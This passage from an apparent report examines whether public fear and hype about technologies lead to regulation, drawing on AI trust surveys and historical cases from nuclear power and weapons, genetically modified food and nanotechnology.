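If doom and hype reduce the public's trust in companies, those companies may face more regulation. Bullock and colleagues used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted between May and July 2023, to estimate how support for slowing AI down and for banning its most advanced forms varied with trust and perceived risk. Perceived risk included the belief that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

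The table shows how much higher or lower support was, in standard deviations, among people whose trust or perceived risk was one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread. The figures adjust for age, gender, politics and other characteristics.

| | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI | Slowing AI, adjusted for perceived risk | Banning advanced AI, adjusted for perceived risk |
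|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | +0.05 (unclear) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | | +0.49 | +0.59 |

Support for rules was lower among people who trusted the companies and higher among people who trusted government. Perceived risk mattered more than any kind of trust. Once the analysis controlled for perceived risk, trust in companies no longer had a clear link with support for bans. People who distrust the companies may want bans because they think the danger is greater.

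The result for government is weaker than it looks. Two of the three questions behind "trust in government" asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which a person can believe without trusting them. Using only the question about trust, the link with support for slowing AI shrinks from +0.23 to +0.09. Before any adjustment, the correlation is negative (−0.28), because people who trust government also tend to trust companies and AI. So the finding is that when two people have the same trust in companies and in AI, the one who trusts government more tends to be somewhat more willing to let it act.

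Bullock and colleagues say their data can't test causation. Distrust of companies may lead people to want rules, but people who already want AI stopped may come to distrust those building it, and a general dislike of AI could produce both attitudes.

If distrust does create demand for rules, a company's warnings of doom could make regulation more likely both by raising the perceived danger and by lowering trust in the company. The 2026 polls are consistent with this. In the Quinnipiac poll that found so little trust in AI leaders, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of technology companies a key predictor of wanting regulation, though this too is a correlation.

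Distrust of government hasn't stopped people from asking it to act. In the October survey where 59% had no trust at all in the national government on data centres, 76% said it was doing too little to regulate AI. But they may want someone else to do the regulating. When Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside both government and industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies. If extreme claims do reduce trust in experts generally, they will also reduce trust in the regulator Americans chose most often.

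## What did fear and promise do to nuclear regulation?

Nuclear technology has a much longer record than AI. Almost from the start, people predicted that it would destroy the world or end poverty, and governments have since dealt with it through treaties, licences and subsidies. Historians and pollsters have had decades to study whether fear, hope or something else led to each of those measures.

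### Doom in 1945, abundance in 1954

On the day the United States bombed Hiroshima, a radio broadcaster said "For all we know we have created a Frankenstein." According to Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, talk of the apocalypse then moved from the religious fringe into ordinary speech. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, immediately wrote an editorial arguing that only a world government could now secure human survival. (This is the same step from catastrophe to world government that worries Peter Thiel.)

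The historian Spencer Weart spent decades studying such language. In a book review, *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, Gordin quotes his view that nuclear energy forms "one of the most powerful complexes of images ever created outside of religions". Crease, in *Nuclear fear revisited*, reports Weart's finding that nuclear disaster plots closely resemble stories told before nuclear technology existed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Images that shape the nuclear debate*, a reviewer sums up the usual plot, which again combines doom and salvation: a mad scientist dreams of a "white city" of hope and creates a monster that destroys the world, and the survivors start a new civilisation.

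Weart argued that these clichés distort how people judge the facts. They may, but stories about destroyed cities also came to mind in 1945 because an American bomb had just destroyed one. The imagery is older than the bomb, but we can't tell from that how much of the fear came from each.

The official promises began in December 1953 with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations. The following year Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a group of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", know famine only as history, and live far longer as scientists learned what causes ageing. Sam Altman has borrowed "too cheap to meter" for AI, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* makes some of the same promises seventy years later.

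Defenders of nuclear power have since said that Strauss meant fusion, then the subject of a secret research programme, not the fission used in reactors. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. Critics have made the promise more specific than it was. Ebinger (2011), in *Three Strikes and Out*, gives it a deadline of fifteen years, but the fifteen years in the speech refer to progress scientists had already made.

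The power companies disliked the slogan. The head of one Ohio utility called it "a myth", because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill, and a trade magazine feared that companies would find it harder to explain their prices. Company heads make many of the grandest promises about AI, but the 1954 promise about nuclear power came from the head of the agency that both regulated and promoted reactors. Congress didn't separate those two jobs until 1974.

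Officials' hopes for nuclear power came with laws that favoured the industry. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private firms build and run power stations while the government kept ownership of the nuclear material. In 1957 Congress also capped companies' liability for accidents. Strauss's slogan can't have produced the 1954 Act, because Congress had already passed it when he spoke. But the pattern resembles the result of the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, in which a hopeful text about AI clearly raised support for subsidies and had little effect on support for rules.

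### First for students, twentieth for experts

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The table gives three of the results, with 1 as the riskiest.

| | League of Women Voters | Students | Business club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
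| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

There were only 15 experts, and the business club shows that lay people didn't all agree. Still, the gap is too wide to dismiss, and later surveys found it again.

The students and League members ranked nuclear power first out of dread, because they thought a bad year could be catastrophic, not because they overestimated how many people reactors kill. They expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. The experts' rankings followed the average number of deaths much more closely. The two groups were partly answering different questions, and neither answer was unreasonable.

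People worry little about X-rays or natural radon gas, so dread of radiation itself can't explain the results. In *The perception gap*, Slovic (2012) points to other conditions, including trust in whoever manages the risk. Some of the distrust over nuclear waste was justified. In *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991) trace the public's reaction to images as old as the discovery of radioactivity, but also to the government's mishandling of waste at its own weapons plants.

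News coverage gave people ways to interpret nuclear power. In a well-known 1989 article, the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani compared the American media's interpretations with opinion polls. When part of the core of the Fermi reactor near Detroit melted in 1966, the accident attracted little attention. Journalists at the time mostly treated nuclear power as progress, and there was hardly any competing interpretation that a meltdown could support.

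Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how journalists presented the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 as a case of runaway technology and unaccountable officials. *Time* put the reactor on its cover under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters looked for construction flaws and incompetent managers at other plants.

News coverage and public opinion both became more critical of nuclear power, but Gamson and Modigliani did not conclude that one simply drove the other. People combined what they saw in the news with their own experience and what friends told them. Opponents also had arguments that the news did not always carry, according to *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis on three decades of their rhetoric. The thesis sorts that rhetoric into four packages: Pandora's Box, Mirage, Devil's Bargain and Mirage Two. The two Mirage names suggest that opponents found unkept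 promises about as useful an argument as danger.

### What *The Day After* did to its viewers

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it (Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*). Because researchers knew the date in advance, they could measure opinion before and after the broadcast, which is rarely possible with a real disaster.

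Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran national telephone surveys on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, both before and after it aired. They found no major change in views of nuclear arms or nuclear war. They also checked contacts with the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilised a new movement. The only surprising change was a rise in support for President Reagan, whose arms policy many people had expected the film to discredit.

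Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found considerable effects on other measures. They surveyed people two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient, and people saw less chance of surviving one, had less desire to survive, and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet more of them intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially those who had watched the film.

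The two studies don't really conflict, since feelings and intentions can change while views on missiles stay the same. Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared in people who hadn't seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around it, which is plausible, but there was other frightening news, such as the Soviet walkout from arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

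Neither study shows a lasting change in attitudes. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that the film affected public opinion. This is a fair description of how people felt in the following weeks, but much less so of what they wanted the government to do.

Officials were already worried about hopelessness in 1959, when Eisenhower's civil defence director complained to the cabinet that *On the Beach*, a film in which the last survivors of a nuclear war choose suicide, was "very harmful" because it left people feeling that nothing could be done. He had a programme of shelters and drills to defend, but the 1983 survey suggests his concern had some basis.

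Reagan may have been the most important viewer of *The Day After*. He saw it at Camp David about a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in a work also titled *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. The diary entry is good evidence of his mood but weak evidence that the film changed his foreign policy. But if Craig is even partly right, an apocalyptic story can affect policy through one official without much changing voters' views of policy.

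### Fallout and the test ban

The Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best case for fear as a cause of regulation. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. In 1954, an American test a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and a crew member died.

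The AEC denied that the tests harmed anyone's health. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how radioactive strontium then appeared in wheat and milk, a magazine ran a series called "Fallout: The Silent Killer", and films featured giant mutant ants. Cousins helped found a campaign group, SANE, which ran an advertisement showing the famous pediatrician Benjamin Spock looking worriedly at a little girl. The alarm had a sound basis, since a tentative government estimate in 2001 put American cancer deaths from fallout at more than 11,000.

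Most histories treat public fear of a real hazard as a main cause of the treaty. Graham (1989) disputes this in *The Politics of Failure*, a dissertation based on hundreds of opinion surveys. Graham noticed that pollsters had been asking two different questions. On average, 60% said yes between 1946 and 1963 when asked whether the United States should go on testing, and 67% supported an agreement with the Soviet Union to stop when asked about one.

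In two surveys in 1955 and 1956, 80% of respondents said the United States should not stop its hydrogen bomb tests, but 62% of that group said it would be a good idea for all countries to agree to stop. Including the 15% who wanted the United States to stop regardless, about 65% of Americans already favoured a mutual ban before SANE existed.

The share of the public that knew about fallout rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961, but only about 10–20% of Americans were worried enough to give it as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban. Graham thinks the campaigners hurt their own cause by pressing for a halt to American tests, a step most people opposed, because this obscured the strong support for a treaty.

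Boyer reports that 77% of Americans wanted to continue the pause in nuclear testing in late 1959. This fits Graham's account quite well, despite the apparent contradiction, because the Soviets were observing the pause too.

Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, makes the opposing case in *Looking Back*. He argues that public concern was a key factor in the pause that began in 1958, and that Cousins personally rescued the treaty talks. Cousins carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and proposed and helped draft the 1963 speech that restarted negotiations. But Cousins's role shows the influence of one well-connected editor more than that of a frightened public.

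The declassified documents that Burr and Montford collected show other motives. Kennedy feared a world in which 15 to 25 countries had the bomb, and particularly wanted to stop China from getting it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Opinion abroad mattered even to Eisenhower, who complained in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

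Public alarm probably mattered most in getting the subject discussed. Graham accepts that fallout helped start the debate and that public pressure led Eisenhower to agree to scientific studies of fallout. In 1959 Eisenhower also took supervision of radiation safety away from the AEC. The treaty itself depended on two governments each having their own reasons to sign.

The treaty also removed one part of the nuclear danger, the fallout that people could find in their milk. It banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but underground tests continued because the negotiators could not agree on inspections. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and public fear then faded quickly. In 1959, 64% of Americans had named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965, only 16% did. A student peace group that had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions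 attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Meanwhile, both superpowers kept building weapons rapidly. Fear of fallout had helped bring about a public health success, but when that fear faded, so did much of the pressure to deal with the larger danger of nuclear war.

### Three Mile Island and the missing orders

On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted in a nearly new reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but little radiation escaped. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier.

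The accident brought new requirements, which raised costs and delayed plants already under construction. A presidential commission criticised the industry, and Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reported a year later that companies and regulators were improving reactors and the qualifications of operators. Critics thought these improvements were far too small. Many people believe that the accident, or the frightened regulation that followed it, ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States.

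New York's Shoreham plant shows how fear could work through such rules. After the accident, regulators required emergency plans for the area around each reactor. Local and state officials said nobody could evacuate Long Island safely and refused to take part in the planning. Lanouette, in *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, lists Shoreham as a rare success, completed after 12 years at a cost of $4.2 billion, but it never went into commercial operation.

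But the industry was in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011) compiled the history of American reactor projects in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all cancellations came before the accident.

Koomey and Hultman offer several other explanations. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, and by about 3% a year afterward. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates reached about 20%, which made a plant that takes a decade to build very expensive to finance. Some builders started work with only a tenth of the design finished. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, where no comparable accident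 had happened.

This is strong evidence against Three Mile Island as the sole cause, but weaker evidence against fear as a cause. The anti-nuclear movement was already active in the 1970s, and a serious fire at an Alabama plant in 1975 had damaged the industry's credibility. Earlier alarm may therefore have caused some of the cost increases before 1979. Koomey and Hultman include changing public perceptions among their causes. In a later article, *Three Mile Island* (2013), Hultman and Koomey call safety concerns "undoubtedly a driver" of public aversion to new plants.

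Poberejsky and Gex (2024) defend the older view in a working paper. They argue that the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet and held back innovation. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented about 2.3 million premature deaths. But they start from an official goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, which was hardly realistic when utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. The estimate depends too heavily on that goal to measure the harm the accident did. Still, the paper draws attention to deaths that safety debates easily miss, because the news never presented people who died from coal smoke as victims of nuclear regulation.

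### How far the comparison with AI goes

When Americans began to debate nuclear doom, their government had already destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, and nobody disputed that the bomb worked. The 2023 extinction statement places AI beside nuclear war, but AI has no demonstrated mechanism for killing everyone, and experts still dispute whether and how it could. Regulators who take the warning seriously therefore have a harder job deciding what to forbid.

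Even after nuclear weapons had been demonstrated, Americans supported a ban that also bound their rival but opposed a unilateral one. Polls on slowing AI could make the same distinction by asking separately about a slowdown that includes China and one that doesn't. If they don't, campaigners and their opponents could both misread the public, as Graham thinks the peace movement did.

Nuclear accidents are a closer match for AI incidents than they were a few years ago. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 resembles Three Mile Island in that the public cared less about the direct harm than about the sign that the people in charge had lost control. But in 1979 a federal agency already licensed every American reactor and could respond to alarm with new requirements within months. Alarm about AI can lead to requirements that quickly only where a regulator has similar powers.

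Civilian nuclear power, with private plants under federal control, is a closer comparison to AI than nuclear weapons are. Governments owned every bomb they tested, so the three that signed the test-ban treaty could carry it out by changing their own behaviour. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years. Private companies build the leading AI systems, so a government has to restrain somebody else. The history of civilian nuclear power also suggests caution about what fear can achieve by itself, because economics and alarm both pushed utilities away from reactors in the 1970s. Use of AI is growing, so alarm would have to work against demand.

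Finally, many people use AI every week, whereas hardly anyone has operated a reactor, and electricity from one is no different from electricity made with coal. People might therefore come to accept AI as they accept X-rays, a hazard they know and benefit from. In YouGov's 2023 survey, however, frequent users of AI were more worried about it than other people were.

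## Why did fear grow around genetically modified food but not around nanotechnology?

Genetic engineering and nanotechnology are closer to AI than the atomic bomb was in one respect, because the worst predictions about them concerned things that had never happened. Genetic engineering alters an organism's genes, often by adding one from another species. Nanotechnology makes and uses materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some people warned that each would release something that could copy itself and never be recalled, while others promised an end to hunger and disease. By 1999 genetically modified (GM) food was front-page news in Britain, and the European Union (EU) had stopped approving new GM products, but most people never heard much about nanotechnology.

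Comparing genetically modified food with nanotechnology can rule out some explanations, including the simplest, that a vivid story about the end of the world is enough to frighten the public. With only two cases, though, we can't prove which of their many differences mattered.

### Asilomar, Cambridge and Frankenstein

Biologists gave the first prominent warnings about genetic engineering. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, in case they created dangerous microbes. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that riskier experiments needed stronger containment and that a few should not take place yet. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines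 along these lines, which applied to researchers with NIH funding but did not bind private companies.

That summer, Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory caused a row in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of an incurable disease or "even a monster", and brought up Dr Frankenstein. The city council called a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. It also asked a board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, to review the issue. After hearing both sides, the board recommended allowing the research with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required, and the council made this law in February 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the moratorium did the industry no obvious harm.

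In 1980 Protestant, Catholic and Jewish leaders wrote to President Carter about the danger of people playing God through genetic engineering. A presidential commission replied in its 1982 report, *Splicing Life*, that it found nothing inherently irreligious in the technique. Paul Lewis, an English professor in Boston, coined the word "Frankenfood" in a 1992 letter to the *New York Times* objecting to the Food and Drug Administration's decision to treat GM food much like other food.

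Americans therefore had Asilomar, a moratorium, religious warnings and the word "Frankenfood" before most Europeans had eaten any genetically modified food. Yet American farmers planted GM soya and maize on a huge scale from 1996, and shoppers ate them without labels and mostly without complaint. In 2000 a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals was found in taco shells, but the United States still continued to plant and approve GM crops.

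### Britain, February 1999

British newspapers had also been fairly friendly to biotechnology for more than twenty years, according to *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for Parliament (Durant and Lindsey, 2000). Shoppers bought a vegetarian cheese made using modified yeast, and in 1995–6 two supermarket chains introduced a GM tomato paste. Some campaigners objected, but consumers received both products fairly well.

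Two events in 1996 changed this. In March, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the government said that BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably spread to people. In the autumn, shipments of American soya arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Because many processed foods contain soya, shoppers who had been free to buy or ignore a labelled tomato paste would soon be eating GM ingredients whether they liked it or not.

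Opposition grew over the next two years. In June 1998 Prince Charles wrote that genetic modification took mankind into realms that belonged to God alone. In August Arpad Pusztai, a food scientist, said on television that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. His institute suspended him for publicising unreviewed results. On 12 February 1999 the *Guardian* printed a letter from about twenty scientists who supported him, and GM food led the national news for eight to ten days. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, examined the experiments a few months later and found them badly flawed.

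Durant and Lindsey think the letter set off the storm but did not cause it, and that another event might have done the same. Several newspapers were already campaigning. The *Daily Mail* and the *Express* were competing for the same readers and tried to outdo each other. Before February, commentary made up about a third of the campaigning newspapers' coverage of GM food and none of the other newspapers' coverage. Newspapers also framed the same facts differently. When Tony Blair said that he ate GM food and thought it safe, the *Mirror* called him "The Prime Monster", while the *Telegraph* reported that he had given GM foods his blessing. The *Guardian* and the *Independent on Sunday* also ran alarming headlines, so the difference in framing did not follow the usual divide between popular and serious newspapers.

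Coverage of GM food also shifted from science journalists to political journalists, who wrote about 32% of the news articles, compared with about 10% by science and technology journalists. The Conservative opposition had broken with a long consensus between the parties and called for a moratorium, which gave political journalists a conflict to report. Many scientists thought the coverage was anti-scientific. This may be because most of the people writing it regarded GM food as a story about politics, the environment or shopping.

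### What rose with the coverage and what came down again

Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The media and genetically modified foods*, were able to do something rare in research on the amplification of risk. They had collected data on attitudes before the increase in British reporting in the spring of 1999, and collected more during it and afterwards. Their three waves show three different patterns:

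| What people thought | During the coverage | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of GM food | Rose | Fell again |
| Benefits of GM food | Fell | Stayed low |
| Trust in the regulators | No effect | No effect |

Perceived risk rose and then fell, as the amplification framework would predict. The lasting change was a drop in perceived benefits, which a survey asking only about fear would miss. Frewer and colleagues say that perceived benefits seemed permanently depressed, although no survey can show what happened after its last wave.

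The result for trust fits the framework less well, because lost trust is one of the ripple effects that Kasperson and colleagues described. Trust may have been so low before the controversy over GM food that it could not fall much further. Knox says that a decade of food scares, including salmonella in eggs in 1988 and BSE in 1996, had already seriously undermined confidence in the food industry and its regulators.

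The coverage reached all of Britain, so Frewer and colleagues had no comparison group, and shops and politics were changing at the same time. Newspapers may also have been following their readers. Durant and Lindsey think that public opinion and coverage reinforced each other, and doubt that editors would have campaigned without expecting readers to agree. HSE (2001), a report for Britain's safety regulator, describes the public as sophisticated users of the media and concludes that the amplification framework is useful for raising questions but does not fully explain the media's effects.

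Other figures are consistent with this rise and fall, though the survey questions differed. According to Just Food, the market research firm Mintel found that the share of consumers who named GM food as their greatest food worry rose from 36% in 1998 to 47% in 1999. By 2007, only about one in five Britons picked GM food from a list of common food worries, and fewer mentioned it without a list, according to University of Helsinki slides that cite the British food regulator.

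The practical consequences lasted longer than the fear. Food companies removed GM ingredients from their products, regulators tightened the rules on releasing GM crops, and commercial planting in Britain became less likely. Supermarkets that had dropped GM ingredients had little reason to bring them back just because customers had stopped thinking about them.

### The moratorium nobody adopted

The British controversy alone does not explain the European moratorium. According to a US complaint, approvals had been blocked since October 1998, four months before the *Guardian* letter. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would hold up new approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Britain did not join them, and Blair's government supported GM food throughout.

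The moratorium was "de facto" because the EU never formally adopted it. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, five member states or the European Commission prevented approvals through action or inaction. The Commission denied that there had ever been a ban on safe products. But a World Trade Organization panel found that a general moratorium had existed between June 1999 and August 2003, and that 24 of the 27 products in the complaint had suffered undue delay (WTO, 2006). It also found that national bans on products the EU had already approved were not based on adequate risk assessments. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had such bans, according to USTR, the American trade office.

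That ruling did not vindicate GM food, because a government can delay a product unlawfully whether or not the product is dangerous. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains that the panel objected to the moratorium as a procedural delay. According to BioWorld (2006), Greenpeace pointed out that the panel had not considered whether GM products in general were safe.

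Mallinson (2018) argues that the European debate over GM food spread to sub-Saharan Africa and slowed the approval of GM crops where better nutrition might do the most good. The United States, which had crops to sell, made a similar complaint to the WTO panel. African governments also had their own reasons for caution, including their exports to Europe. Still, if the crops would have helped, European caution did the most harm to people who could not vote in Europe.

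### Grey goo

Nanotechnology started out with a more extreme doomsday scenario than any in the GM debate. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. They would bring material abundance and repair the ageing body. But if some escaped and kept copying themselves, they could reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. Drexler called this the "grey goo" problem, and the name became so popular that in 2004 he said he wished he had never used it.

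In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy feared nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three might replicate without control, and he proposed giving up some lines of research. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a laboratory and hunts people, became a bestseller. In 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM crops, called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials. British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared "grey goo". He later wrote that he had never used the term and did not believe in grey goo, though he did want more caution.

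The promises made for nanotechnology were almost as large. In January 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative and spoke of detecting tumours when they were only a few cells in size. The initiative's plan had "the next industrial revolution" in its title.

So nanotechnology had a doomsday scenario with a memorable name, a famous scientific critic, a popular thriller and the same prince. In 2004 a member of the Royal Society's nanotechnology working group wrote in Physics World that hardly a week seemed to pass without a new scare story or a breakthrough. The group, set up jointly with the Royal Academy of Engineering, published its report that July. The report treated self-replicating machines as too remote to need regulation and concentrated on the more ordinary question of whether very small loose particles could harm people who breathed them in. It recommended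 more research and tighter rules in the meantime.

Lord Sainsbury, the minister who commissioned the report, had faced newspaper attacks in 1999 over his biotechnology interests. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) thought he had wanted to "park" an emerging controversy by having eminent scientists declare nanotechnology safe. It thought this had backfired because the report supported some of the critics' concerns. His motives are hard to check, but the report left campaigners with less to expose because it dismissed grey goo while admitting gaps in the rules.

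### An opinion about something unfamiliar

Most people's views of nanotechnology were based on very little information. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of 1,862 Americans from December 2006. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, including 53% who had heard nothing. Yet nearly nine in ten gave an opinion on whether its risks or its benefits were greater, with 53% choosing the benefits and 36% the risks.

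Among people who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81% expected more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of the rest. Optimists had taken this pattern as a sign that the public would warm to nanotechnology as people learned more. Braman and colleagues tested the idea by giving about 350 participants two extra paragraphs, one on benefits, such as stain-resistant clothes and better treatments, and one on possible harms to health, the environment and privacy. The other 1,500 or so read only a short definition.

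They also sorted people by their values. "Hierarchical individualists" accept differences of rank and dislike interference with markets, while "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and collective responsibility. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers mean that people thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

| Group | Definition only | With balanced information |
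|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (*Nature Nanotechnology*, 2009) found that information about nanotechnology barely changed the average opinion of it but moved cultural groups in opposite directions. People who were already familiar with nanotechnology also worried less about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease. Learning about nanotechnology would not explain their lower worry about these other risks, so the paper concluded that the same outlook made people both curious about the technology and relaxed about its risks.

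They describe this as strong confirmation, which somewhat overstates the result, since each group moved by only 0.16 points and the tests were one-sided. But the design is sound, and two short paragraphs are very little exposure.

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes two follow-up experiments. In one, participants read arguments from fictional experts and tended to side with whichever expert seemed to share their values. When people saw experts like themselves on both sides, groups with different values moved closer together in their views. In the other experiment, some texts presented nanotechnology as protection from something frightening, such as arsenic in drinking water or an attack with biological weapons, and these texts made people think nanotechnology was riskier. Kahan and Rejeski suggest that anxiety about arsenic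 spread to the technology meant to protect people from it. Promises that AI will save people from a threat might have a similar effect.

They also warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM food, but no comparable conflict followed. This doesn't refute the experiment, which measured what happens when people receive information about nanotechnology, because most people never received any.

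### The religious country that funded it anyway

Dietram Scheufele and colleagues examined religion as a different source of resistance in *Religious beliefs and public attitudes toward nanotechnology* (2009). They compared a 2007 survey of American adults with a 2006 European survey that asked identical questions and covered twelve countries, according to WWRN's *Religious 'shun nanotechnology'*. Fewer people in the more religious countries found nanotechnology morally acceptable. Devitt (2008), in *For nano, religion in U.S. dictates a wary view*, reports that the link remained after the researchers allowed for differences in scientific literacy, school performance and research funding.

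The national figures don't fit neatly with the claim that people in religious countries had more moral doubts about nanotechnology. The share of people who agreed that it was morally acceptable ranged from 33.5% in Ireland to 82.4% in Belgium. The share who disagreed was highest in the United States, at 24.9%, and lowest in Italy, at 7.3%, although Italy was supposed to be one of the religious countries with moral doubts. Many Italians may have given answers in the middle, but that isn't the same as objecting. An earlier analysis of the American survey, reported by SSTI, found that 29.5% of 1,015 adults considered nanotechnology morally acceptable. That is below the supposed minimum in Ireland, so the researchers must have counted the answers differently. With only thirteen countries, statistical adjustments can't separate the effect of religion from everything else that distinguishes Ireland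 from Belgium.

The study is still useful here because its main result counts against the idea that religious unease drives regulation. Americans had the most moral objections to nanotechnology, yet their government funded it heavily. Europeans were mostly more secular than Americans and much more hostile to GM food. The phrase "playing God" may express what some people dislike about a technology, but it doesn't predict which countries will restrict it.

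### Which differences mattered

Personal exposure to a technology seems to matter mainly when people know about it and can't refuse. This would explain why the British accepted a labelled tomato paste and turned against unlabelled soya. Exposure alone wouldn't explain why people feared GM food more than nanotechnology, because they were exposed to both. Grey goo existed only in books, but by 2008, as Devitt notes, more than 1,000 products using nanotechnology were on sale, and people rubbed some of them into their skin as sunscreen. Diabetics had also been injecting insulin from genetically modified bacteria since the 1980s without a public revolt.

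Fear may also have grown around GM food because it did not benefit shoppers. GM soya, for example, helped farmers control weeds. In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) used a survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries to examine whether the lack of benefit mattered more than the risk. They grouped respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations.

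| What people saw in GM food | Share of the sample | Their position |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and risk | 18% | 52% wanted to encourage it |
| Benefit but no risk | 14% | 81% wanted to encourage it |
| Risk but no benefit | 62% | 83% opposed it |
| Neither | 6% | Not analysed further |

Among people who saw a risk, support was at least 35 points higher if they also saw a benefit. Among people who saw a benefit, support was 29 points higher if they saw no risk. Perceived benefit therefore mattered somewhat more than perceived risk, but both mattered. In focus groups in ten countries, people asked why anyone should change food that was already good and plentiful, but they generally approved of biotechnology in medicine.

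People who already disliked GM food may have denied its benefits for that reason (the affect heuristic), so it is hard to tell whether seeing few benefits made people fearful. In Britain, perceived benefits fell during the hostile coverage, so the controversy probably caused part of this perceived lack of benefit.

The BSE scandal fits the timing of the British reaction well. Durant and Lindsey found that a quarter of the articles on GM food in January 1999 also mentioned BSE or related terms, compared with 13% over the whole period, and they take this as strong support for the view that BSE helped trigger the reaction. It shows that journalists connected the two. But about 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in April 1997, more than four years before Austria found its first case of BSE. Although Austrians could have read about BSE in Britain, the scandal seems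 more likely to have made the reaction faster and angrier than to have been necessary for it.

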